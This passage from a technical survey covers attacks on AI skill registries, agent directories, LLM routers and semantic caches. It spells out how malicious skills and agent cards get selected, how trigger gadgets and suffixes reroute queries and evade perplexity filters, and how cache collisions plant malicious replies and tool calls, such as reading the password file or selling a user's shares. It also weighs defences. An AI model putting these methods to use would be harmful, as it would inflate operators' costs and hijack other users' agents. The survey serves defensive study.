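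| Cisco Skill Scanner with GPT-5.4 | 2 of 24 | 1 of 8 | 3.2% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with Qwen3.8-27B | 18 of 24 | 6 of 8 | 2.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 | 4 of 8 | 8.1% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector with Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 24 | 7 of 8 | 4.2% |

The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of scanner, and the smaller open model did better than GPT-5.4. Even the best combination missed five CORSA packages. At its false-positive rate, a registry the size of ClawHub would have to review about 2,700 harmless skills.

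All the packages carried the same type of harmful script, and nobody had tried to hide it from the scanners. An attacker who hid the script would probably get more packages through. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) found that rewording or moving malicious instructions often got them past a copy of ClawHub's review process.

### Attacks through the description alone

Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCascade*, leave the instructions and scripts alone and change only a skill's metadata. Their attacker copies a genuine skill and then

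1. has a language model write eight versions of it that describe the same ability in different ways,
2. uses some of these versions to draft new metadata and keeps the rest as competitors,
3. has a model choose between the draft and the competitors on four sample tasks, three times each in shuffled order, and
4. rewrites the best draft using the reasons it lost, for up to three rounds.

The attacker doesn't need to query the victim's retriever. The tests used four collections of about 18,000 to 30,000 skills, and the agent saw the five top-ranked skills. GPT-5.4 chose the planted skill for 74.2% of new tasks on average. The skill ranked first for 49.8% of these tasks and reached the top five for 92.8%.

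The varied descriptions mainly help the skill rank first, while the competition mainly helps it get chosen. Without the competition, the skill still ranked first for 49.0% of tasks, but the agent chose it for only about 50%. Without the varied descriptions, it ranked first for 36.2% and the agent chose it for 59.8%.

The selection rate averaged 63.3% across four defences, each tested separately. Two of the defences were scanners for dangerous skills, but the skills in this test contained no harmful script, so the result is weak evidence of whether those scanners would catch a complete attack.

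Saha and colleagues studied search and selection separately, using 100 ClawHub skills. To test search, they added about 20 tokens to each skill's file to move its embedding towards a query such as "email" or "tax". On an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases, reached the top ten in 80% and reached the top three in 56%. The top-three result is more impressive than the top-ten result because each skill competed with only 20 others from its category, so chance would put it in the top ten about half the time and in the top three about 15% of the time.

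Triggers written for other embedding models were much weaker. They reached the top ten in only 50–62% of cases on the OpenAI model.

Saha and colleagues also tested a ranking formula based on ClawHub's, which adds a bonus for popularity to the scores for matching words and meaning:

$$\text{score} = S_{\text{words}} + S_{\text{embedding}} + 0.08 \log(1 + \text{downloads})$$

If the logarithm is natural, ten downloads add 0.19 points and 579, the average in the sample, add 0.51. Both are large compared with typical differences in cosine similarity. Altered skills with no downloads won 94% of comparisons with newly published skills at launch, but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the other skills had gained downloads by then. Counting downloads may therefore offer some protection, provided attackers can't fake them.

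In the selection test, the agent chose between a skill and a copy whose description had one extra sentence, such as an exaggerated claim or a claim of trustworthiness. Four models, including GPT-5, picked the copy 77.6% of the time on average.

### Why the rates differ

| Test | Competition | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORSA | 2,000 benign skills | Ranks first and its script runs | 22.0% |
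| MetaCascade | About 18,000–30,000 skills | Agent picks it from the top five | 74.2% |
| Saha and colleagues, search | 20 skills in the same category | Reaches the top ten | 80% |
| Saha and colleagues, selection | The original skill | Agent picks it | 77.6% |

MetaCascade was tested on the largest collections, yet its success rate was far higher than CORSA's. One reason is that its agent could choose a skill ranked second to fifth, and the attack counted as a success even if nothing harmful ran afterwards. The tasks were also easier to match, because Wen and colleagues generated them from the skills they copied, while a CORSA skill had to cover up to 13 tasks that called for different skills. Their main comparison doesn't include an unaltered copy, so it is hard to tell how much of MetaCascade's 74.2% comes from the new metadata.

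Wen and colleagues also ran SkillJect, whose skills ranked first for only about 5% of tasks but reached the top five for about 74%. The agent chose them for about 28% of tasks, so for an agent that picks from a shortlist, the router would cut SkillJect's success by closer to 72% than to 87–97%.

### Agent directories

An agent can also hand work to other agents. The agent that assigns the work, called the orchestrator, usually chooses between them by reading their descriptions. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, each agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file with the agent's name, description, skills and web address. A2A doesn't specify how to search for cards. Once an orchestrator has a set of cards, it puts their text in its language model's context. The studies below test how the orchestrator chooses from these cards, not embedding search.

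In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model near-identical agent cards and 106 requests to book flights. The models chose the agent with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. When one agent's description repeated the same text three times, they chose that agent 89.6% of the time. They chose a positively worded description over a negative one in about 98% of cases, and the more positive of two descriptions with similar tones in 84%. This was a small test on one kind of task with older models, but it suggests that an attacker may not need hidden instructions to get an agent chosen.

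A manipulated description can do damage even when the orchestrator gives the work to another agent. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) altered only the description of a database agent. The planner then also changed how it used the command-line and web agents, and the system completed fewer tasks.

There is little evidence of such attacks in public use so far. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people, judging only by the cards' text, rated 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card, which otherwise read like advertising, included a claim that its agent should be the top recommendation for cryptocurrency tools.

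They also had nine language models look for manipulated cards. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of 600 attacks that the researchers had inserted into real cards, and wrongly flagged one of 60 untouched ones. On the 310 public cards, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, too many for it to work as an automatic filter. The tests didn't check whether the altered cards would have fooled an orchestrator.

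A2A lets owners sign their agent cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a signature shows who published a card and that nobody has changed it since, but doesn't stop the owner from lying in it.

### Routing without descriptions

Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, propose a router called ANTAP that never reads what agents write about themselves. It tests each agent in advance on a set of trusted questions. An agent scores 1 on a question if it answers correctly and uses no forbidden tools, and −1 otherwise. From the question embeddings $Q$ and the scores $Y$, the router computes one vector of weights per agent:

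$$W = Y(QQ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Q$$

For a new request with embedding $z$, the router computes $Wz$ and picks the agent with the highest score. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from becoming too large.

Suppose the test questions have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\lambda = 1$. An agent that passes only the first gets the weights (0.5, −0.5), and one that passes only the second gets (−0.5, 0.5). For a request at (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first question, the agents score 0.1 and −0.1. The request therefore goes to the first agent, and neither agent can change this by rewriting its description.

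ANTAP ignores agents' descriptions, so attacks on those descriptions can't affect its routing. In tests with four benign agents and one malicious one, ANTAP chose the malicious agent for 0.2–0.4% of requests, compared with 67–75% for a router that read the descriptions. The comparison somewhat overstates ANTAP's advantage, because the text-reading router ran on a model with only 3 billion parameters and the malicious agent failed every test question, which made it easy for ANTAP to avoid. EmbedLLM, another router that learns from test results, chose the malicious agent for only 0.9–5.8% of requests, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from ignoring the descriptions.

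ANTAP also did well against agents with a hidden backdoor, choosing them for at most 2.4% of requests that contained the trigger. But half of the test questions contained the trigger too. When Alsheich and colleagues removed those questions, the rate was still at most 4.6%, largely because the backdoored agent got only about 33% of ordinary questions right, compared with 71% for the best benign agent. They didn't test a capable agent that behaves well during testing and has an unknown trigger, which would be a much harder case.

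The drawback is that nobody can add an agent just by publishing a description. The operator has to run each new agent on the whole question set, which had 1,000 questions in the main experiments, and protect that set from tampering. The questions also have to resemble the work the agents will do. After this setup, routing took 27 milliseconds per request in one test, compared with 428 for the text-reading router.

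An attacker can still target the request's embedding. In the last experiment, all the agents were benign, but some refused harmful requests and others complied. The attacker had full access to the router and added up to 16 tokens to each harmful request to steer it to an agent that would comply. This worked 55–63% of the time against ANTAP. Against EmbedLLM, three tokens raised the rate from 64% to over 86%.

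ANTAP's flat result is less reassuring because ANTAP sent 54.55% of harmful requests to a compliant agent even without an attack. (This figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 64.77% for the same test.) ANTAP had only 32 harmful examples to learn from, and more might help.

The attack was also fairly weak. It tried at most 80 replacements per position, from a list of about 3,000 common words, and stopped after eight rounds. ANTAP's scores are linear in the embedding, so an attacker can favour one agent over another with text that moves the embedding in the direction of the difference between their weights. GASLITE searches for text whose embedding matches a given direction, and would be a stronger test.

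## Attacks on routers that choose a language model

Unlike skill and agent routers, which choose between descriptions that an attacker may have written, a model router chooses between language models that the operator has picked. The attacker therefore has to manipulate the query. The router usually has two options, a cheap weak model and an expensive strong one. The weak model can handle many everyday requests, so an operator who reserves the strong model for hard ones saves money and loses little quality. An attacker can undo the saving by making easy queries look hard.

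### The threshold rule

The router gives each query $x$ a score $S(x)$, typically the estimated probability that the strong model would answer it better, and compares the score with a threshold $\tau$:

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} M_{\text{weak}} & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \\ M_{\text{strong}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The operator sets the threshold $\tau$ on sample queries so that a chosen share of them goes to the strong model. If four typical queries score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.25 sends half of them to the strong model. If a trigger adds 0.2 to every score, all four go to the strong model.

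The threshold suits only the kind of traffic used to set it. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) reports that a threshold based on general chat queries sent about 98% of multiple-choice and maths questions to the strong model, even without an attack.

### Four ways to score a query

The main studies attack four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project. All four learned from queries for which people had compared different models' answers.

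| Router | How it scores a query | Use of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | Looks at how the models did on past queries, giving more weight to similar ones | Compares embeddings directly |
| Matrix factorisation | Combines the query's embedding with a learned vector for each model | Classifies a learned representation |
| BERT classifier | A small fine-tuned model predicts whether the strong model wins, ties or loses | Classifies a learned representation |
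| Fine-tuned language model | Llama-3-8B predicts how well the weak model would answer, from 1 to 5 | Classifies a learned representation |

Similarity-weighted ranking fits a strength $\xi$ for each model afresh for every query, using cosine similarities as weights. The score is then

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{\text{weak}} - \xi_{\text{strong}}}}$$

The other three routers don't compare the new query with stored ones. An attacker still changes the query's vector, but aims to push it across a learned boundary between easy and hard queries. The vector doesn't have to land near any particular item.

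### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues use the term control plane for a system that decides which language models handle an input. The operator has a policy for it, for example that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of $n$ queries may go to the strong model:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R(x_j) = M_{\text{strong}}] \le \epsilon$$

The control plane has integrity if attackers can't break the policy by choosing what to send.

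An attacker who only wants to increase the operator's costs can send any text that scores highly. It is harder to alter queries that someone wants answered so that they score highly without making the answers worse. A user might do this to get the strong model at a discount. If an application charges 1 cent per query and the strong model costs 3 cents, each rerouted query saves the user 2 cents.

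### Searching for a trigger

Shafran and colleagues place a trigger of ten tokens, which they call a confounder gadget, in front of the query. The search starts with ten copies of one token and repeats these steps up to 100 times:

1. Pick one of the ten positions at random.
2. Draw 32 random replacement tokens for that position.
3. Score each resulting trigger and keep the best, or the current one if nothing beats it.

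The program stops early after 25 rounds without improvement. It needs at most about 3,200 scores, which took about half an hour on one graphics card for the slowest router.

To find a trigger that works on any query, the program scores the trigger by itself. This works even though adding a query often lowers the score, because the trigger only has to raise the query's own score above the threshold.

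The paper calls this attack white-box, but the search needs only the router's scores, not the gradients that HotFlip uses.

The researchers also tried telling the router to treat the query as complex, using four wordings. With matrix factorisation, these instructions moved no queries to the strong model and moved 31–100% of the strong model's queries to the weak one. This kind of router computes a score and doesn't follow instructions, so an instruction only adds ordinary words to the query. With the BERT classifier, one wording moved 98–100% of queries to the strong model, presumably because it happened to resemble a hard query.

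Adding random tokens to a query can make a router treat it as hard, but not reliably. Ten random tokens moved 97% of open-ended questions to the stronger model when the router used similarity-weighted ranking, almost as many as an optimised trigger did. When the router used matrix factorisation, they moved only 6% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 78% for an optimised trigger.

### Results on open-source routers

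Shafran and colleagues set each router to send about half of its queries to the strong model, then tested ten triggers per router. The table shows the share of queries that would have gone to the weak model but moved to the strong one. In the last column, the triggers come from the other three routers.

| Router | MT-Bench (open questions) | MMLU (multiple choice) | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU, transferred triggers |
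|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100% | 90% | 98% | 53–82% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% | 16–66% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44–56% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% | 74–81% |

Triggers written for the target averaged 94% across all three benchmarks, and transferred triggers averaged 70%. Transferred triggers of 50 tokens reached 84%. All four routers were trained on the same data, though, so triggers would probably transfer less well to an unrelated router.

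### Commercial routers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried the same 40 triggers on three commercial services, using 72 open-ended questions. The services kept their scoring secret, so all the triggers were transferred from other routers.

| Service | Strong share before | Effect of the triggers | Cost of the 72 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79–91% of the weak model's queries | $0.13 before, $0.21–0.23 after |
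| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of 40 triggers moved every query | $0.03 before, $0.25 after a successful trigger |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15–21% of the weak model's queries | Not measured |

The attack on NotDiamond rerouted few queries, although the paper describes it as still effective. NotDiamond normally sent 18% of queries to the weak model, and the triggers moved 15–21% of those to the strong one, which is three or four of every hundred queries overall. The triggers also moved 1–3% of queries in the wrong direction, to the weak model.

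A newer attack is much stronger against OpenRouter. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only which model the service picks. The attacker sends 120 queries, which cost $0.98 in total, and trains a surrogate to predict the service's choices. The surrogate is a weighted mixture of open-source routers and one small classifier that takes MiniLM embeddings as input. The attacker then runs a gradient search on the surrogate to find a suffix that works for many queries.

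The suffix raised the share of OpenRouter queries sent to expensive models from 27% to 74%, averaged over six datasets. Shafran and colleagues' method reached 44%. The price per token rose 2.7 times on one dataset and 2.9 times on another. The only defence tested, inserting spaces into the suffix, barely reduced its effect on three open-source routers.

Tang and colleagues needed to know which model answered to run their attack, but GPT-5's web interface didn't reveal this. They therefore reused their OpenRouter suffix there on 50 questions. A judge model preferred the answers with the suffix 64% of the time, and the style of those answers looked more like that of GPT-5's slower reasoning mode. These results suggest that the suffix affected routing, but a 64% win rate on 50 questions could be luck.

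### What rerouting costs

If the strong model costs $p_s$ per query, the weak model costs $p_w$ and the strong model receives a share $s$ of the traffic, the average cost per query is

$$C = s \, p_s + (1 - s) \, p_w$$

If a trigger moves a fraction $u$ of the weak model's queries to the strong model, the strong model's share of all queries rises from $s$ to $s + u(1 - s)$. Suppose the strong model costs 1 cent per query, the weak one costs 0.1 cents, and an application handles 10,000 queries. The table shows what happens if every query carries a trigger with $u = 0.9$.

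| Strong share before | Bill before | Strong share after | Bill after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19.00 | 91.0% | $91.90 | 4.8 times |
| 50% | $55.00 | 95.0% | $95.50 | 1.7 times |
| 82% | $83.80 | 98.2% | $98.38 | 1.2 times |

Operators who save the most by routing can therefore lose the most money to an attack. This is also why a successful trigger multiplied the OpenRouter bill by eight but the Unify bill by only 1.7.

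An attacker who is an ordinary user controls only part of the traffic. If 5% of queries carry the trigger in the middle row, the bill rises 3.7%, from $55.00 to about $57.03. To do serious damage, the attacker has to send a great many queries or get the trigger into other users' queries.

### Effect on the answers

A user who wants better answers cheaply also needs the strong model to answer well despite the trigger, and it usually does. In a few cases, the model commented on the jumble of characters before answering the question.

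With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, accuracy on school maths rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, depending on the router. Where the two models were about equally good, the answers stayed about the same.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model, maths accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, which is higher than the 57% Shafran and colleagues report for that model on its own. Rerouting alone shouldn't make the system more accurate than its better model. The paper doesn't comment on this discrepancy, which may come from differences between the sets of test questions.

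### Getting past a perplexity filter

A string of random-looking tokens is easy to spot. A perplexity filter caught 97% of the queries altered by one trigger against similarity-weighted ranking, and wrongly flagged 3% of normal queries.

Shafran and colleagues then added the filter to the objective:

$$\max_c \; S(c) - \alpha \, |\mathrm{PPL}(c) - \rho|$$

Here $c$ is the trigger, $\mathrm{PPL}$ is its perplexity, and $\rho$ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary queries. The search favors triggers whose perplexity is close to $\rho$, because text that is too predictable also stands out. With the new trigger, the same filter caught none of the altered queries.

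When the attacker avoided the filter, the average share of queries rerouted fell from 94% to 81%. For the BERT classifier on multiple-choice questions, it fell from 100% to 66%. Across ten triggers per router, perplexity still separated altered maths queries from normal ones somewhat better than chance, but not well enough for a usable filter.

### Cost and quality at three levels of access

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested attacks in both directions, towards the strong model to raise costs and towards the weak model to lower quality. They compared three kinds of attacker:

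- **White-box:** The attacker has the router's gradients and uses HotFlip. This was practical only for the fine-tuned language model.
- **Grey-box:** The attacker sees the router's scores and uses Shafran and colleagues' search.
- **Box-free:** The attacker sees nothing of the router. GPT-4o reads a set of hard queries (or easy ones, for the reverse attack) and writes a readable introduction with the same features.

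Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced the box-free method in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*. They noticed that queries sent to the strong model tend to be long and to contain formal statements of a task. The method was not strictly box-free in these tests, because Zhang and colleagues picked the sample queries using scores from the same four routers they then attacked.

The strong model, GPT-4o, answered 58 of 100 school maths questions correctly, and the weak one, Mixtral 8x7B, answered 14. Before the attack, each router sent half of the questions to each model. "Moved" is the share of the other model's questions that the trigger rerouted, and "score" is the system's accuracy after the attack.

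| Router and original score | Access | Moved to strong | Score | Moved to weak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, 34.0 | Grey-box | 98.6% | 57.6 | 74.2% | 18.1 |
| | Box-free | 90.4% | 55.3 | 38.8% | 25.9 |
| Matrix factorisation, 38.0 | Grey-box | 99.2% | 57.6 | 94.8% | 15.1 |
| | Box-free | 62.8% | 48.9 | 77.4% | 18.7 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking, 38.0 | Grey-box | 89.6% | 56.0 | 71.4% | 21.5 |
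| | Box-free | 79.4% | 53.3 | 17.8% | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned language model, 33.0 | White-box | 69.2% | 50.4 | 8.6% | 34.3 |
| | Grey-box | 85.8% | 54.9 | 10.4% | 33.8 |
| | Box-free | 41.0% | 44.4 | 29.8% | 25.7 |

Mixtral ran on the researchers' own machines, so they counted only GPT-4o's charges. On that basis, the attacks multiplied the bill by about 1.4 to 2.0. The maximum is 2.0 for a router that already sends half of its queries to the strong model.

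The white-box attack did worse than the grey-box one, even though it requires more access to the router. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues optimised its triggers on everyday questions and tested them on maths.

Lowering quality was generally harder than raising costs, because adding strange text tends to make a query look more difficult, and the attacker needs it to look easy. When the router was a fine-tuned language model, some triggers meant to favour the weak model sent more multiple-choice and open-ended questions to the strong one. But the grey-box attack on the matrix factorisation router cut the maths score from 38.0 to 15.1, almost down to Mixtral's own score.

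Rerouting can also weaken safety behaviour, because cheaper models are often worse at refusing harmful requests, as *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) also found.

### Which router is safest?

Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without trained parameters, such as similarity-weighted ranking, are the most robust. The results above don't support this, since grey-box triggers rerouted 89.6% of the questions that similarity-weighted ranking would otherwise send to the weak model.

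The disagreement may come partly from what each study measures. Those triggers raised the router's score by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 87 for matrix factorisation. That was enough to change most of this router's decisions because its scores are so close together. The median score was between 0.221 and 0.229 for each of four very different sets of queries. A router like this therefore looks stable if one measures only how far its scores move.

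Lin and colleagues also attacked routers during training. Routers often learn from public ratings of models' answers, so an attacker can submit false ratings that teach the router to associate a particular phrase with a chosen model. The attack succeeded in up to 97.93% of cases.

Routers may lose little accuracy without embeddings. In *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026), a router that checks for 128 text patterns chose correctly 76.43% of the time, compared with 76.41% for the best embedding-based router. It also performed well when wording and formatting changed. However, the reported robustness tests don't cover optimised triggers, and an attacker who learned the patterns could write them into a query.

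### The RerouteGuard detector

Zhang and colleagues' defence checks each query before it reaches the router. Its detector is a small language model that reads two queries and predicts whether they are of the same kind, meaning both are normal or both contain triggers. About half of the mixed pairs consist of a normal query and the same query with a trigger added, so the detector can't rely on differences in topic.

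Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = 0.65 \, L_{\text{pair}} + 0.35 \, L_{\text{contrast}}$$

The pair loss penalises wrong predictions. The contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of normal queries together, does the same for queries with triggers, and pushes the two groups apart.

In use, the detector compares a new query with four normal ones and blocks it if at least three of the comparisons come out as "different". This takes about 0.009 seconds.

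The comparison with normal queries matters a lot, because when Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to judge each query alone, it wrongly flagged over 85% of normal multiple-choice and maths questions.

RerouteGuard detected nearly all the triggers in the main tests. The paper reports an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. In a separate test on 11,421 genuinely hard queries, accuracy was 96%, so the detector would have blocked about 460 of them. Users most need the strong model for hard queries like these. An operator could reduce the harm from such mistakes by sending flagged queries to the weak model instead of blocking them.

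The near-perfect detection rate applies to familiar attack methods, because the test triggers were new but came from the same three methods as the training triggers.

Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks. An attacker who could see the detector's output and the router's scores had a 0% success rate. An attacker with access to gradients from both rerouted 26–32% of the weak model's queries, down from 86–99% without the detector.

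Neither result shows how well the detector would work against a determined attacker. The grey-box attack used a single weight to balance the two goals and scored the trigger without a query, although the detector sees the trigger and query together. The printed formula for the white-box attack appears to reward triggers that the detector recognises, which may be a notation error. Zhang and colleagues didn't adapt the readable box-free triggers, although an attacker with access to the detector's output could have a language model keep rewriting them until they pass.

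Limiting spending doesn't require recognising the trigger. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users with an unusually high share of queries sent to the strong model, or adjusting each user's threshold to keep that share steady. This would sometimes deny the strong model to people with hard questions, and an attacker could get around it by opening new accounts.

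## Attacks on semantic caches

A semantic cache can answer a query without calling a language model, because it reuses the reply to an earlier, similar query. If an attacker sent that earlier query, another user may receive a reply that the attacker chose. After a rerouting attack, by contrast, a language model still processes the user's query.

### How one user's query answers another's

For a new query $q$, the cache finds the nearest key $k$ (the text of an earlier query) and reuses its reply if

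$$\cos(E(k), E(q)) \ge \tau$$

If no cached query is similar enough to the new one, the language model answers, and the cache stores the new query with its reply. The default similarity threshold $\tau$ is 0.8 in GPTCache and Microsoft's Azure, and 0.75 in Amazon's AWS.

Operators often share one cache among all users. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* that one person rarely asks similar questions twice, so most of the savings come from reusing replies across users.

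Because the attacker can't write to the cache directly, they have to send a query that makes the language model produce the reply they want and whose embedding is close to that of the target question. The cache then stores the query and the reply. A language model can compare a planted document with other passages, but the cache returns the stored reply directly to the next user who asks the target question.

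### Semantic keys as fuzzy hashes

*From Similarity to Vulnerability*, which presented CacheAttack in January 2026, compares semantic keys to hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short key. In a secure hash function, the slightest change to the input produces an unrelated key (the avalanche effect), so an attacker can't work gradually toward a collision, in which two different inputs have the same key. A semantic cache, however, should give nearby keys to different wordings of the same question. The paper therefore calls these keys fuzzy hashes and concludes that semantic caches are naturally vulnerable to collisions.

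It also derives a bound. Let $h$ be the share of incoming queries that match a given cached query, and $v$ the share for which its reply would be correct. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match}) \ge 1 - \frac{v}{h}$$

If the cached reply suits 2% of queries but 5% match its entry, at least 60% of the matches are wrong. If only 1% match, the bound is −1, which any error rate satisfies. The bound is therefore useful only when more queries match the entry than the reply suits, and it doesn't measure how hard collisions are to find.

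The argument applies to caches that rely on similarity alone to decide whether to reuse a reply. A cache could instead use similarity to find a candidate and then check whether its reply fits the new query, but that check needs to use different information. Comparing the two queries a second time evidently doesn't help much. GPTCache already does this with another model, and Wu and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against it 78–94% of the time without any knowledge of the models.

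### How CacheAttack finds collisions

The attacker is an ordinary user who can't see the target's embedding model, vectors or threshold. They start with a malicious instruction $p$ and search for a suffix $s$ that brings it close to the victim's question $v$, using gradients from a surrogate embedding model $g$:

$$\min_s \; 1 - \cos\big(g(p \oplus s), g(v)\big) + \lambda \, \mathrm{PPL}(p \oplus s)$$

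The second term penalises high perplexity to help the text get past filters. The suffix begins with a word telling the language model to ignore what follows, so that the suffix changes the embedding but not the reply.

To check a candidate, the attacker

1. sends the malicious query, so that the cache stores it with its reply,
2. sends the victim's question, and
3. measures how long the answer takes, since cached replies arrive faster.

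The attacker learns to tell cache hits from misses by timing exact repeats of earlier queries, which should hit, and queries with random text added, which should miss. The attacker's program fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of the times in each group, then assigns each new measurement to the more likely group.

CacheAttack-1 checks every candidate on the victim's cache and has to wait for old entries to expire between attempts. CacheAttack-2 first checks candidates on the surrogate and sends only the promising ones to the target.

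The tests used 50 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows how often the victim's question retrieved the planted entry and, for GPTCache, how often the reply was malicious.

| Method | GPTCache, entry reused | GPTCache, malicious reply | AWS, entry reused | Azure, entry reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 36.2% | 33.7% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| CacheAttack-1 | 86.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 88.3% |
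| CacheAttack-2 | 83.1% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 86.7% |

The paper's headline hit rate of 86% appears to be the average of the 86.9% and the 85.8% for another kind of cache, which stores a model's intermediate calculations instead of its replies. The hit rate counts reused entries, while CacheAttack-1 produced malicious replies in 81–83% of cases.

### Transfer between embedding models

The researchers also optimised suffixes on each of four small public embedding models and tested the suffixes on caches that used the same model or one of the other three. The table shows the hit rate on the same model, then the highest and lowest rates on a different one.

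| Optimised on | Cache uses the same model | Best transfer | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 78.6% (to GTE) | 49.8% (to BGE) |
| GTE | 92.1% | 80.1% (to MiniLM) | 52.6% (to BGE) |
| E5 | 94.0% | 81.7% (to BGE) | 55.9% (to MiniLM) |
| BGE | 93.1% | 86.9% (to E5) | 50.7% (to MiniLM) |

The GPTCache results above come from suffixes optimised on BGE and tested on E5, the most favourable pair of different models in this table. With a less similar surrogate, the hit rate could fall to about half. The high rates on AWS and Azure suggest that transfer can work on commercial models too, but the paper doesn't explain why transfer worked so much better there than between some public models.

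### Hijacking an agent's tools

A cache inside an agent may store tool calls as well as text. To test this, the researchers took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, and planted a request to read the computer's password file. The agent's query retrieved the planted entry 90.6% of the time. The share of correct tool calls fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and the share of correct answers from 87.0% to 3.2%. (The paper's definitions describe the 8.7% as malicious calls, but that would contradict the hit rate and the paper's own discussion.)

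Every case used the same malicious request, and the researchers had already confirmed that the language model would comply with it. The test therefore shows how reliably collisions work, but gives little evidence of how often a model would comply with other harmful requests.

In a separate demonstration, the attacker sent a query that led a financial agent to sell 5,000 shares of a stock, and the cache stored the order. When another user then asked about market news, the agent executed the cached order and sold shares from that user's account.

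### Attacks without an optimised suffix

Wu and colleagues show that an attacker may not need an optimiser. In their simplest attack, the attacker copies the target question and adds an ordinary request, such as asking the model to introduce one particular café after a question about cafés in San Francisco. The added text can also be false background information or an order to ignore the question. The three versions succeeded 76–93% of the time on AWS, Azure and Alibaba's cloud service, with 500 attempts per test.

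The attack also worked when users worded the question differently. In a test on GPTCache, 95.7% of paraphrases retrieved the poisoned reply. When the attacker optimised the text for the exact question, the share fell to 70.0%, presumably because the optimised text fitted that wording too closely.

Genuine entries can block the attack. If the cache already holds a similar question, the attacker's query may retrieve that entry's reply and never be stored. Even if it is stored, a genuine key may be closer to the victim's wording than the attacker's key is. But entries expire, by default after ten seconds in Alibaba's cache, so an attacker can wait for the genuine entry to expire and then keep resending the query. Wu and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $0.90 a day.

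Alibaba confirmed the risk and agreed to add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper came out.

### What a higher threshold does

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives five real examples of the problem with relying on a threshold. All the scores below come from a small E5 model, and each row has its own new query.

| Stored query | Cosine with new query | $\tau$ = 0.90 | $\tau$ = 0.96 | $\tau$ = 0.98 |
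|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: paraphrase about John Adams's wife | 0.996 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Poisoned: question about a death date, plus a false year | 0.974 | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| Poisoned: CacheAttack text about a bridge | 0.950 | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Poisoned: question about an actor's brother, plus a false name | 0.941 | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Valid: polite question about the longest English word | 0.939 | Hit | Miss | Miss |

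Raising the threshold to 0.96 blocks two of the three poisoned entries but loses one of the two valid hits. Blocking the third entry, the false year, requires a threshold above 0.974, which only the closest paraphrase passes. No threshold keeps both valid hits while blocking even one poisoned entry.

In their full tests, Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold until it rejected about 5% of valid hits. This blocked 95.5% of CacheAttack's entries, but only 37.2% of those made with Wu and colleagues' method and 24.0% of a new kind of entry, in which a language model works a false answer into a question of normal length. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their attack stayed about equally strong until the threshold passed 0.95.

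A strict threshold also loses much of the benefit of caching. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured this on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches, with no attacker. "Wrong" is the share of all requests that received a wrong cached reply.

| Threshold | Chat, hits | Chat, wrong | Search, hits | Search, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
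| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Even at 0.99, about 7% of chat hits and 13% of search hits were wrong. The true error rates are probably lower, because a human check found mistakes in the benchmarks' labels for very similar queries. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports that, on 10,000 synthetic requests that looked alike but never repeated, every reply GPTCache reused was wrong.

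A cache called vCache learns a separate threshold for each entry. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, it kept wrong replies below 1% of requests but answered at most 3.6% of requests from the cache.

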